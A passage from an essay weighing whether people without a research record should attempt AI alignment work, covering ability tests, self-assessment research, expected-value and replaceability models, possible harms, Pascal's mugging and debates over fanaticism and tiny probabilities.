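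So the sceptic's assumption looks wrong, at least for this test. He had allowed that a careful enough test could work, and was criticising ordinary IQ tests. The study also bears on step 2, since none of these children had a research record when they took the SAT. Newswise reports that about twenty years later they were as likely to hold tenure-track posts at top research universities as people who had been graduate students in leading science and engineering programmes in 1992. The test, taken at age twelve, therefore predicted that outcome about as well as admission to one of those programmes did.

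However, a doctorate is a low bar for work that is supposed to need rare ability. By age 38, only nine of the 320 had refereed papers in mathematics, and only nine had them in computer science. Most had gone into other work, so the figures don't show how many could have done such research if they had tried. The scores also brought the children opportunities. About half of them skipped a grade, and 95% got through school faster in some way. An adult with an old SAT score may not have had the same help. In a 2015 blog post, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, a former participant remarks that the project could be called a study of youths who were talented at standardized tests. He adds that children in the 1970s took the SAT without practice. A high score after months of coaching is presumably weaker evidence of ability.

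A single measure of ability also leaves out whether a person is stronger in mathematics or verbally. Lubinski and colleagues divided the group by whether a child's mathematical score was well above, well below or close to the verbal score. Among those stronger in mathematics, 34% wanted a graduate degree in mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences, compared with 8% of those stronger verbally. In the 2012 exchange, Yudkowsky's defender said that his verbal scores had been even higher than his mathematical ones, and that such people often become writers.

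Lacking such a score is no reason to be discouraged. If the rates Kell and colleagues give apply generally, people in the top 1% of ability hold only about 12% of all doctorates, and people at the one-in-10,000 level hold about one in 450.

### Errors in both directions

Most people have no result of this kind and rely partly on their own impression of their ability. The best-known evidence against relying on that impression is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they ranked. Students in the lowest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd, while those in the highest quarter placed themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning thought that people who lack a skill often also lack the ability to notice that they lack it. This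 is close to Yudkowsky's belief that people can't tell apart the levels above their own.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that much of the pattern would appear even if nobody had this special blindness. Philipp Freund and Nadine Kasten combined many studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of about 0.33 between people's estimates of their own mental ability and their test scores. With a correlation that low, people at the first percentile of ability will on average rate themselves at about the 22nd percentile of all self-estimates, and people at the 99th will rate themselves at about the 78th. The worst overrate themselves and the best underrate themselves simply because the estimates are so inaccurate. If most people also think they are a little above average, the result looks much like Kruger and Dunning's. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people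 in 2020 for an effect beyond these two and found little sign of one.

The critics dispute the explanation, but self-assessment is no more reliable if they are right. Someone who rates their own ability more highly than 99% of other people rate theirs should expect, on that evidence alone, to be at about the 78th percentile. Modest people should likewise raise their estimates. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that on difficult tasks the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst did, because everyone tended to place themselves low. Research is difficult, so able newcomers may be especially likely to underrate themselves, although nobody seems to have tested this in alignment research.

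The discussion of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post objecting to the habit of telling people that they fall below some threshold of ability, includes stories of both errors. One commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months before attending a workshop in 2015. There, a senior member of the community said the commenter was probably not smart enough for alignment, but two years later the senior member admitted to having been wrong. The commenter adds that they have not yet produced impressive research. Another person had felt obviously unqualified in 2017, ignored the feeling, and was glad of it. A third had tried the work, fallen short, and wished they had given up sooner, because they were happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job.

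We can't tell from these stories which error is more common. People who took discouraging advice and left are less likely to read the forum, so we would hear less from them whether or not the advice was right. The stories show that experienced people misjudge newcomers too, so an expert's first impression should count as another imperfect test.

### Whether success in one field carries over

Yudkowsky argues that even a brilliant research record in mathematics or physics doesn't make someone a safe choice for alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by MIRI, he writes that one can't pay celebrated geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argues that they earned their reputations in fields where it is quickly obvious which results are good, and may not do as well where it isn't. They also chose fields where their talent would be easy to see,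 even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And he thinks alignment requires a rare gift that they probably don't have. He concedes that very talented people, especially if they are young, interested and well read in the subject, have a better chance than a random person.

The claim that the gift is rare repeats the base-rate argument, and it holds only if success in other fields is a weak sign of the gift. The point about feedback has some support. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only in regular environments where they can learn from feedback. A mathematician's sense of which idea will work may therefore be a poor guide in alignment. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgment, and a mathematician can also reason slowly and learn a new subject.

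Many commenters discussed what the gift consists of. One agreed that alignment was not short of mathematical ability, and said that the people whose ideas Yudkowsky valued tended to have a long-standing curiosity about philosophy and many other fields. This commenter thought a talent for forecasting might be a better sign than a talent for proofs. Another thought that people could at least recognise the necessary skill. Just as professors of English could tell whether the mathematician Terence Tao had any talent for writing, alignment researchers could judge after a trial period whether his early ideas were promising. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that very few people can judge such ideas.

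Others thought that Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong lesson from how little progress the field had made. One commenter said that the people behind the best theoretical work of the previous decade were very smart but not academic superstars, and that adding a dozen more like them at each of a dozen universities would bring alignment level with fields that do make progress. Another said it was a mistake to assume that a young field can use only geniuses, and proposed offering secure research posts to large numbers of mathematicians. Yudkowsky's pessimism about outsiders has hardly been tested. In the discussion of alignment careers, someone asked how many psychologists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour had ever thought seriously about the problem.

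If Yudkowsky is right that success in another field is little evidence of ability in alignment, his claim also weakens the case against people without a record, because failure in that field is little evidence of inability. A mediocre physicist then has less reason to despair than step 2 suggests, and can judge their chances only from the base rate, which is low, and from how they do when they try the problem itself. The claim is much less plausible for experimental alignment work, where feedback is quick and a good record in machine learning is probably strong evidence of ability.

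## The expected value of making the attempt

Step 3 is the claim that an unproven person would do more good by taking the best alternative than by attempting the research. The inequality pV < A tests this only crudely, because it allows just two outcomes, a success of fixed worth and a failure worth nothing. People who try may also make a small contribution, or do some damage. A fuller calculation is

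net value = Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − hᵢ) − A,

where the sum runs over the levels of ability that the person might turn out to have. For each level, pᵢ is the chance that the person is at it, mᵢ is the marginal contribution of someone at that level, and hᵢ is the harm that such a person does along the way. A is the opportunity cost, the expected value of the best thing the person gives up. The attempt is worth making if the result is above zero.

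Marginal contribution is the difference one more person makes, given everyone already working. It can be much smaller than the value of what that person produces, since somebody else might have produced it. The opportunity cost has to cover the same period as the attempt. Someone who tries research for six months gives up six months of other work, and someone who takes a doctorate gives up about five years. Applying for a place takes far less time. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship*, published by the fellowship's organisers, gives a similar formula with separate terms for the income a fellow gives up and the cost of applying.

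### An illustrative case

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person has a 2% chance of making a contribution worth 100 units, an 18% chance of making one worth 3, and an 80% chance of contributing nothing. The best alternative is worth 3, and for now nobody does any harm. The attempt is then worth

0.02 × 100 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.80 × 0 = 2.54,

which is 0.46 less than the alternative, so the person should not make it. But if the chance of the large contribution were above about 2.5% instead of 2%, the attempt would win. It would also win if the large contribution were worth more than 123 units, or the alternative less than 2.54. The chance of a small contribution matters much less, and would have to rise from 18% to a third to change the verdict.

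Nobody knows their chance of doing outstanding research to within half a percentage point. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 2.5% one with reasonable confidence would take the results of about 3,000 comparable people. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the field of technical AI safety had the equivalent of only about 600 full-time workers in 2025.

Someone who doesn't know the chance can still do the calculation by averaging the plausible figures. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is 3.7%, and the attempt is clearly worthwhile, with an expected value of 4.24 units. However, nearly all of that average comes from the 10% guess, so anyone who can't rule out a high figure will tend to get a favourable answer, even without evidence for that figure.

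### Karnofsky's case against rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized calculations of this kind in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against people who multiplied several guesses together, admitted the product was very rough, and acted on it anyway because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high. He objected that this gives no extra weight to estimates backed by good evidence. By this reasoning, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives.

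Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, a starting expectation based on what similar things have turned out to be worth. Most people would prefer a restaurant that averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews to a new one that averages 5 stars over three. A beer-rating site he cites applies such a prior by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the old one 4.70.

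Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out a more general version. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Suppose a person's actions have usually been worth about zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that a new action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. The adjusted value is

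X/(X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Larger estimates count for less because an error ten times as large cuts the weight of the estimate to a hundredth. Karnofsky thought that people who multiplied their estimates by 10% or 1% to be cautious were often not nearly cautious enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates should move towards a prior, but thought that a bell curve was the wrong prior for the most extravagant claims. The same doubt applies to research, because if contributions are heavy-tailed, one worth a hundred times the usual amount is rare but not astonishing, and an estimate of 100 should shrink much less than it would under a bell curve. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread. Starting from the same published figure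 of $100 to save a life, he calculated a prior of about $4,500 if most charities' cost-effectiveness ranged over a factor of 10,000, and $260 if it ranged over a factor of ten.

Karnofsky's argument also supports step 3 less than it might seem to. It favours alternatives with good evidence behind them, such as some health charities, over research on AI alignment. But in this dispute the alternative is often to pay for other people's alignment research, and estimates of what that achieves are just as rough. If the whole field is less valuable than people think, m and A both fall. That leaves the estimate of the person's own ability, for which the natural prior is the base rate.

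The adjustment doesn't rule out long shots either. Karnofsky helped start the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

People who compare many careers are also likely to overestimate the one that looks best, even if each estimate is unbiased. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* warns that the exaggeration grows with the uncertainty. Suppose that ten careers are all really worth 3 units. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking career will seem to be worth about 4.5 on average. If the standard deviation is 5, it will seem to be worth about 10.7. Alignment research is especially likely to rank first by mistake, because estimates of its worth are among the least certain.

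In the comments on the GiveWell post, Amodei suggested that maximizing expected value may be the right goal, but that writing out the probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to pursue it. He thought rules of thumb and intuition tend to work better. This advice is little help to unproven people, whose intuitions about their own ability are also likely to be poor.

### Average and marginal contribution

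Several people have nevertheless tried to estimate the expected impact of a career in AI safety. In 2022, Jordan Taylor published a table of such estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, covering different opinions about AI and the long-term future. For the scenarios where safety work plausibly mattered, Taylor assumed the alignment community had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided the benefit by the number of people expected to work in the field. Taylor concluded that only someone with an unusual combination of confident beliefs could think the work was not tremendously valuable.

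A commenter objected that dividing the field's total effect by the number of researchers gives the average contribution, while a person choosing a career needs to know the marginal one. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster. On average, each accounts for 0.01 percentage points. But if 500 researchers would already have had an 8% chance, the other 500 added only two percentage points, or 0.004 each. Taylor accepted the objection, added a correction factor to the spreadsheet behind the table, and offered to update the table. Someone else doubted that anyone could know how the chance of success depends on the number of researchers, since some achievements may need a whole organisation. In that case, each extra person might add more than the last until the organisation was complete.

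Taylor also considered the possibility that a few researchers do most of the important work. Even then, a random member of the field should expect to make the average contribution, which is much higher than the typical member's, because they might be one of those few. This is correct, but an unproven person is not a random member of the field. Another commenter pointed out that people can reasonably guess how their contribution will compare with others', and that someone with published research and a place in a top doctoral programme has a much higher expected impact than someone without them.

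*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, starts with the effect of adding one more researcher. The student assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%. One more average researcher in a field of N people then cuts the remaining risk by about 0.074/N, or one part in 15,000 for a field of 1,100. If we count doublings from the first researcher, the average member has contributed about nine times as much as the newest.

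The student then allowed for a beginner's low output and for a career that might end when very capable AI arrived, around 2033. The student counted only 30% of the result, because someone else might have done much of the same work, and estimated that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended health charities.

In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the student had given the group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when it was 25%. Correcting this would multiply the answer by about 33, since the answer is roughly proportional to that chance. The student now endorses the article only as showing what sceptical assumptions imply, and admits that neither the 5% nor the 30% is based on any data.

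It would have been just as easy to make an error that large in the other direction. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* argues that we don't know how effective such work is, not that the work is bad.

Both estimates also leave out the main subject of step 3, the chance that an unproven person may never become a safety researcher. Taylor and the student calculated only the value of someone who does. The student based the figures for a beginner's output on a study of tenured staff at Norwegian universities, where the less productive half wrote 15% of the papers. That sample did not include people who never got a post. Commenters also questioned the choice of alternative, since someone who cared about AI risk could donate to AI safety instead, and would probably need to give far less than $1 million a year to match the researcher.

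As the field grows, each newcomer contributes even less. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 300 technical workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If each doubling of the workforce cuts risk by the same proportion, one more person in 2025 reduced risk by about half as much, proportionally, as one more person in 2022. The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork, and one reader suspected that the true number was 50–100% higher. If it was twice as high, each newcomer contributed half as much as the published figure implies.

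### Replaceability

Diminishing returns reduce what a person adds by joining a growing field. If the number of posts is fixed, a newcomer who gets one also keeps someone else out. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. The usual example is a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and performed most of those operations, the first surgeon saved far fewer than a hundred additional lives by taking it.

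The charity 80,000 Hours made this argument prominent and later apologised for oversimplifying it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity says it had sometimes implied that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero once we subtract what the replacement would have done. But an employer who can't get its first choice may hire nobody, and the first choice is often much better than the second. Whoever misses out on the job can also do something useful elsewhere, and may displace another person in turn. 80,000 Hours worried that its earlier advice had put some people off valuable jobs.

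These qualifications help proven candidates most. An employer who has struggled to find a good researcher loses a lot if that researcher declines. Someone who barely gets a post ahead of several similar applicants is much easier to replace. A person who works unpaid on a neglected question displaces nobody, but may still be replaceable, because somebody else may reach the same result later. If that would have happened a year later, the person's contribution is the value of having the result a year sooner.

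*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) calculates how much an applicant can expect to add when employers choose the best people from a pool. In the model, the applicant knows nothing about their rank in the pool, and employers see everyone's quality perfectly. The applicant's expected contribution depends on how widely talent varies.

Suppose first that applicants' value follows an exponential distribution, which has a fairly light tail, and that 100 people apply for ten posts. The ten people hired will on average be worth about 3.3 times as much as the average applicant. But each displaces someone nearly as good, so the expected gain from a successful application is only the value of an average applicant. With 1,000 applicants, the people hired are worth about 5.6 times the average, but the expected gain from a success is the same and the chance of success falls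 from 10% to 1%.

If the tail is heavy, a success in a larger pool is worth more, because the winner may be far better than the person displaced. With one moderately heavy tail, quadrupling the pool doubles the value of a success but cuts the chance of it to a quarter, so the expected value of applying halves. Crowding reduces the value of an application whether or not the tail is heavy, but much more slowly if it is. The model probably overstates how well employers choose, because they can't see the quality of people with no record. A good but unproven applicant may lose to a worse one who has published a paper.

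The model also includes the cost of failure. Its main example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for work in AI safety. If she stops donating during those months and doesn't find a job, the causes she supported lose her donations and gain nothing in return. Trying may still make sense for her if she badly wants to do the work herself. But many people may reason as she does, so people can keep applying even when each additional applicant does more harm than good. Nobody has published the data on success rates or the spread of talent that would show whether the field has reached that point.

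### Whether a small chance of being very good is enough

In 2022 the forum user tlevin argued that this kind of uncertainty was a reason to try technical safety research for a few months, since people can't know whether they could be very good at something until they try it. Because careers differ so much in impact, he thought people should start with the one in which they would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and move to the next best only when they have evidence that they won't be. He ranked technical safety research first, so he thought even a small chance of being very good at it justified an attempt.

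The argument gives people some reason not to rule themselves out because their friends seem cleverer. tlevin thought many people did this and were choosing careers to protect their status. He calculated that adding 0.01% to all technical work is worth more than adding 0.1% to policy work if the technical work is more than ten times as valuable. A person can therefore do more good as a weaker member of an important field than as a stronger member of a less important one.

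But a list that ranks options by what people could achieve if they were very good ignores how likely they are to be very good. A 2% chance of contributing 100 units has an expected value of 2, while a 30% chance of contributing 20 has an expected value of 6. Starting with the first option makes sense only if a short trial will show whether it is hopeless, and tlevin did propose a trial of only a few months. He also made exceptions for people with a high opportunity cost and for those who had studied reasonably hard for the mathematics SAT and still scored below 700. He admitted that his advice might be wrong if the field needed "super-geniuses" and merely very able people got in the way. He was about 70% confident that more than half of early-career effective altruists should try.

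In May 2023 he withdrew the conclusion. He thought most early-career effective altruists should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work or advocacy, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else. Governance had come to seem more tractable to him than before, and alignment research less so. He still stood by much of the reasoning, including the advice that people choose the most important work unless they have good evidence that they are much better suited to something else.

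He gave no sign in his explanation that he had changed his mind about how many people have the talent. In terms of the formula, he had lowered m and raised A. If the large contribution in the example is worth 50 units instead of 100, and the alternative 4 instead of 3, the attempt is worth 1.54. The chance of the large contribution would then have to be about 7% for the attempt to be the better choice. Someone with a 3% chance should have tried under the old figures but should not under the new ones, even though their ability is the same. So step 3 can become true or false for someone without any new evidence about their ability.

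### Harm

Every figure so far has assumed that the worst result of an attempt is nothing. Failed attempts can do harm too, most obviously by taking up senior researchers' time. Suppose that a mentor spends an hour a week for a year with a newcomer who never produces anything, and that the mentor's own research is worth 20 units a year. Fifty hours out of a working year of 2,000 cost the field 0.5 units. If we put that harm in the 80% case, the attempt in the example is worth

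0.02 × 100 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.80 × (−0.5) = 2.14

instead of 2.54, and the chance of a large contribution has to be about 2.9% before the attempt wins. Strictly, the mentor also spends the time when the newcomer does well. Charging it in every case lowers the total to 2.04.

Weak work can also mislead people. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argued that it is very hard to have no effect, because nonsense distracts people and exaggerated claims feed false hopes. A flawed argument that a system is safe could do much more damage if a company relied on it. AI has also made it easy to produce research that looks finished, as the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed. A beginner who publishes such a paper may spend less effort on it than the people who have to check it.

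Good research can do harm as well. Another commenter on the same estimate believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so hastened its development. To allow for this, the student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. The commenter thought that explaining why past safety work had done harm mattered more than adjusting the numbers, and would not advise anyone to start a career in AI safety without such an explanation.

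The danger is greater when many people can act independently. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a risky result. If the members judge the step separately, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. Suppose publishing would do one unit of harm, and each researcher's estimate of its value has an error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each researcher then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58% among five researchers and 97% among twenty. A single researcher whose errors are twice as large has a 31% chance of making it. Inexperienced people may well be worse judges of such risks, but they can avoid most of the problem by asking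 others before they publish and accepting the majority's view.

Some people think the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that most people pursuing careers in alignment research probably do more harm than good, because the companies building powerful AI can use almost any result they produce. On this view, only a few hundred people will contribute much to the companies' progress, but nobody can identify them in advance, so the companies need to train and employ thousands. Persuading talented young people not to train would therefore slow the companies down.

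If the companies gain by taking on thousands of people because they can't tell who will matter, an alignment field that can't tell either has the same reason to take on many unproven people. The participant avoids that conclusion only by believing that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed and that enough people can already understand a good plan if one appears.

In a separate exchange, another participant replied to such worries that a bright doctoral candidate would hardly delay powerful AI by staying out of mainstream AI research. The participant added that the candidate would learn much less by avoiding important problems, and could choose not to publish a worrying discovery. But as someone else pointed out, most individuals' expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero. One of these small effects could still be much larger than the other, and step 3 depends on which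 is larger.

The reply works better for people who turn out to have little ability. Someone who can't produce a useful result is unlikely to produce one that speeds up AI, so that kind of harm would come mainly from people who succeed. If the 100-unit contribution in the example also did 10 units of harm by helping AI companies, the attempt would be worth 2.34 instead of 2.54, before subtracting anything for the mentor's time. Less able people are more likely to do harm by using up mentors' time or publishing misleading work. They can reduce both harms by asking for little supervision and showing their results to a competent critic before anyone relies on them.

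## Small chances of success and the meaning of wasted effort

Suppose a person has a 2% chance of making a contribution worth 200 units, will otherwise achieve nothing, and has an alternative worth 3 units. Trying has an expected value of 4 units, more than the alternative, but the person has a 98% chance of failing. According to the argument's fourth step, high stakes do not make up for so small a chance of success.

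Whether that is plausible depends on how small the chance is. A 2% chance of personal success is slightly better than the chance of drawing the ace of spades, and people take worse odds when they apply for very competitive jobs. The chance of personally deciding a large outcome, such as whether AI causes a catastrophe, is far smaller. In the University of Pennsylvania student's model, one more average researcher reduces the risk by about one part in 15,000. If the risk is 25%, that researcher has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. Someone with a 2% chance of becoming such a researcher has about a 1 in 3 million chance of averting it. Philosophers also discuss bets that offer an astronomical payoff at odds of one in many quadrillions. A person could refuse all such bets and still think a 2% chance is well worth taking.

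### Pascal's mugging

The best-known thought experiment about tiny chances with huge stakes is a variation on Pascal's wager, which holds that the prospect of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God's existence. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our world to kill an enormous number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a few symbols can express a number with more digits than there are atoms in the universe, so he can increase the number of victims much faster than his story loses credibility. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to multiply probabilities by payoffs would let such threats override everything else. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

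*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal guesses that there is one chance in 1,000 that the man is honest and refuses, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal then lowers his estimate, because he doubts that the man has so much money. Finally the mugger claims to have magic powers that can provide any number of happy days, and he offers 1,000 quadrillion of them. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has these powers and will keep his word. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

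The mugger succeeds because he chooses the payoff himself and can raise it until the expected value favours paying him. Pascal also has only the mugger's word that paying will bring the reward. Neither is true of a 2% chance of producing good research, which people can estimate roughly from how similar people have fared. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises the way people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

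The 1 in 3 million chance of averting a catastrophe is harder to classify, because it is tiny but the payoff need not be astronomical. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, taking the chance would save about 2,700 lives on average, even without counting future generations. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that chances of one in a million or more should not be compared to the mugging. The average researcher in the student's model would meet that threshold, but the unproven newcomer would not quite reach it. Adding trillions of possible future people to the stakes brings the case closer to the mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a man in a pub tries to get a free pint with an argument of this sort, based on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

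Yudkowsky has denied that the case for Friendly AI work rests on tiny probabilities. In a 2013 post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, he disowned all arguments about existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts. He argued that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance, and people should worry about that instead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is far-fetched, but it does not show that an unproven person has more than a tiny chance of reducing that danger.

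Yudkowsky has also become much more pessimistic. In an April 2022 essay, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and urged people to measure their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, however low. By that measure, doubling a tiny chance is an achievement, which is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 2013.

### The argument for ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One common reason for maximizing expected value is that someone who takes the same bet thousands of times will usually gain close to its expected value per bet. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough for very rare gains to average out. A person who accepted the mugger's offer every day for a century would still have less than one chance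 in 200 billion of ever receiving the reward.

His other example is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible value of n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ, or one dollar, to the expected prize, and n has no upper limit, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet a player wins $4 or less three times out of four, and has only about a 1 in 524,000 chance of winning a million dollars. Someone who maximized expected winnings would give everything they owned to play, and would almost certainly end up poor. Monton concludes that a rule that needlessly ruins people with near certainty can't be right, and that ignoring tiny probabilities avoids this.

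The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set the threshold below which a chance should be ignored at one in 10,000. By that standard, people should ignore both a 1 in 60,000 and a 1 in 3 million chance of averting a catastrophe. A threshold of one in a quadrillion would exclude neither, but would still be enough to stop the mugger. A 2% chance of success is 200 times Buffon's threshold, so Monton's argument does not support the fourth step for anyone whose chance is really 2%.

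The main objection to any threshold is that the size of a chance depends on how we divide up our choices. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who ignored risks below one in 10,000 would never look, but crossing once a day for sixty years would give them about a 16% chance of such an injury. Adding up the risks over a lifetime solves this problem, but only by changing what counts as one choice, and people can divide choices in many ways.

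Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes an improbable event also stops caring how improbable it is, or how bad it would be. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small chances either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A person with these preferences could pay for each exchange and end up where they began.

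### The argument for fanaticism

The opposite view, which decision theorists call fanaticism, is that no chance is too small if the payoff is large enough. More exactly, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some payoff so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure benefit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends this view without assuming that we should maximize expected value.

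He begins with an argument from Nick Beckstead. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still, and each further step again lowers the probability slightly and makes the payoff vastly larger. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and more steps can make it as small as we like. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then an option with almost no chance of saving anyone is better than saving one life for certain.

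To avoid fanaticism, we must deny that "better than" carries over from one trade to the next, or hold that at some point no increase in the payoff can compensate for a slightly smaller chance. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of these faults or is reckless, as fanaticism is. Wilkinson admits that some people will consider it only a minor drawback to stop trading at some point.

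Wilkinson's later argument is harder to resist. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. The total value of the world also includes lives they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, and they may be very unsure how well those lives went. The sure option helps the total reach a given target only if everything else falls short by no more than one life. If their uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, such a narrow shortfall is so unlikely that a long shot at saving enough lives gives at least as good a chance of reaching each target, and a better chance for some. Wilkinson shows that one particular long-tailed distribution with a spread of about a million lives is enough.

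Nearly everyone accepts stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every target and more likely to reach some. Under this principle, our cautious person must choose the long shot because they are uncertain about ancient Egypt, although nothing they do can affect what happened there. Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilization, and that years of study would remove it. The person would know in advance that, whatever they discovered, they would go back to preferring the sure life. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

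The obvious objection is that a fanatic pays the mugger. In a dialogue in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Satan offers Pascal a minute chance of a magnificent future for everyone, but if Pascal loses, everyone on Earth is tortured for fifty years. Satan repeats the offer every fifty years, and Pascal keeps accepting although he expects the torture to last a billion years. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small chances are poor. In one study, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people round 1% down to zero, their feeling that a 2% chance of useful research is hopeless is also weak evidence.

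A stronger objection, from Kosonen, is that a principle very like the one behind the Indus Valley argument also counts against fanaticism. Suppose the prizes in a St. Petersburg game are lives saved, and they rise very quickly. A fanatic who has played will always have saved some finite number of lives, and will prefer a fresh game to that result, even if one life must be lost to enter it. So the fanatic knows before playing that they will want to exchange the first game for a second, although the second is the same game with one life lost. Neither side can therefore claim to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

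People deciding whether to do research don't have to settle the dispute over fanaticism. Wilkinson reports an argument by Christian Tarsney that our uncertainty about distant parts of the universe is probably great enough for stochastic dominance to favour many long shots with chances of one in a billion or better. If that is right, someone who rejects fanaticism may still have to accept a 1 in 3 million chance of averting a catastrophe, if enough is at stake. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to a physical theory that works well in ordinary conditions but fails at very high speeds. Similarly, a decision theory that fails for chances of one in 10 quadrillion may still be reliable for chances of one in fifty.

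### One person and a hundred people

A group may be likely to succeed even when each member is very unlikely to. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if they all ignore chances below 3%, nobody tries and the problem stays unsolved.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed errors of this sort in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the five is to ignore small chances when the stakes are high or many people face the same choice. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will cause a catastrophe on any given day. If a reactor has a thousand such components, we should expect a catastrophe about once every three years. Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about one person's choices over time in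 *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. When considering the whole series of choices, all but the most cautious people would want to take the option with the highest expected value every time.

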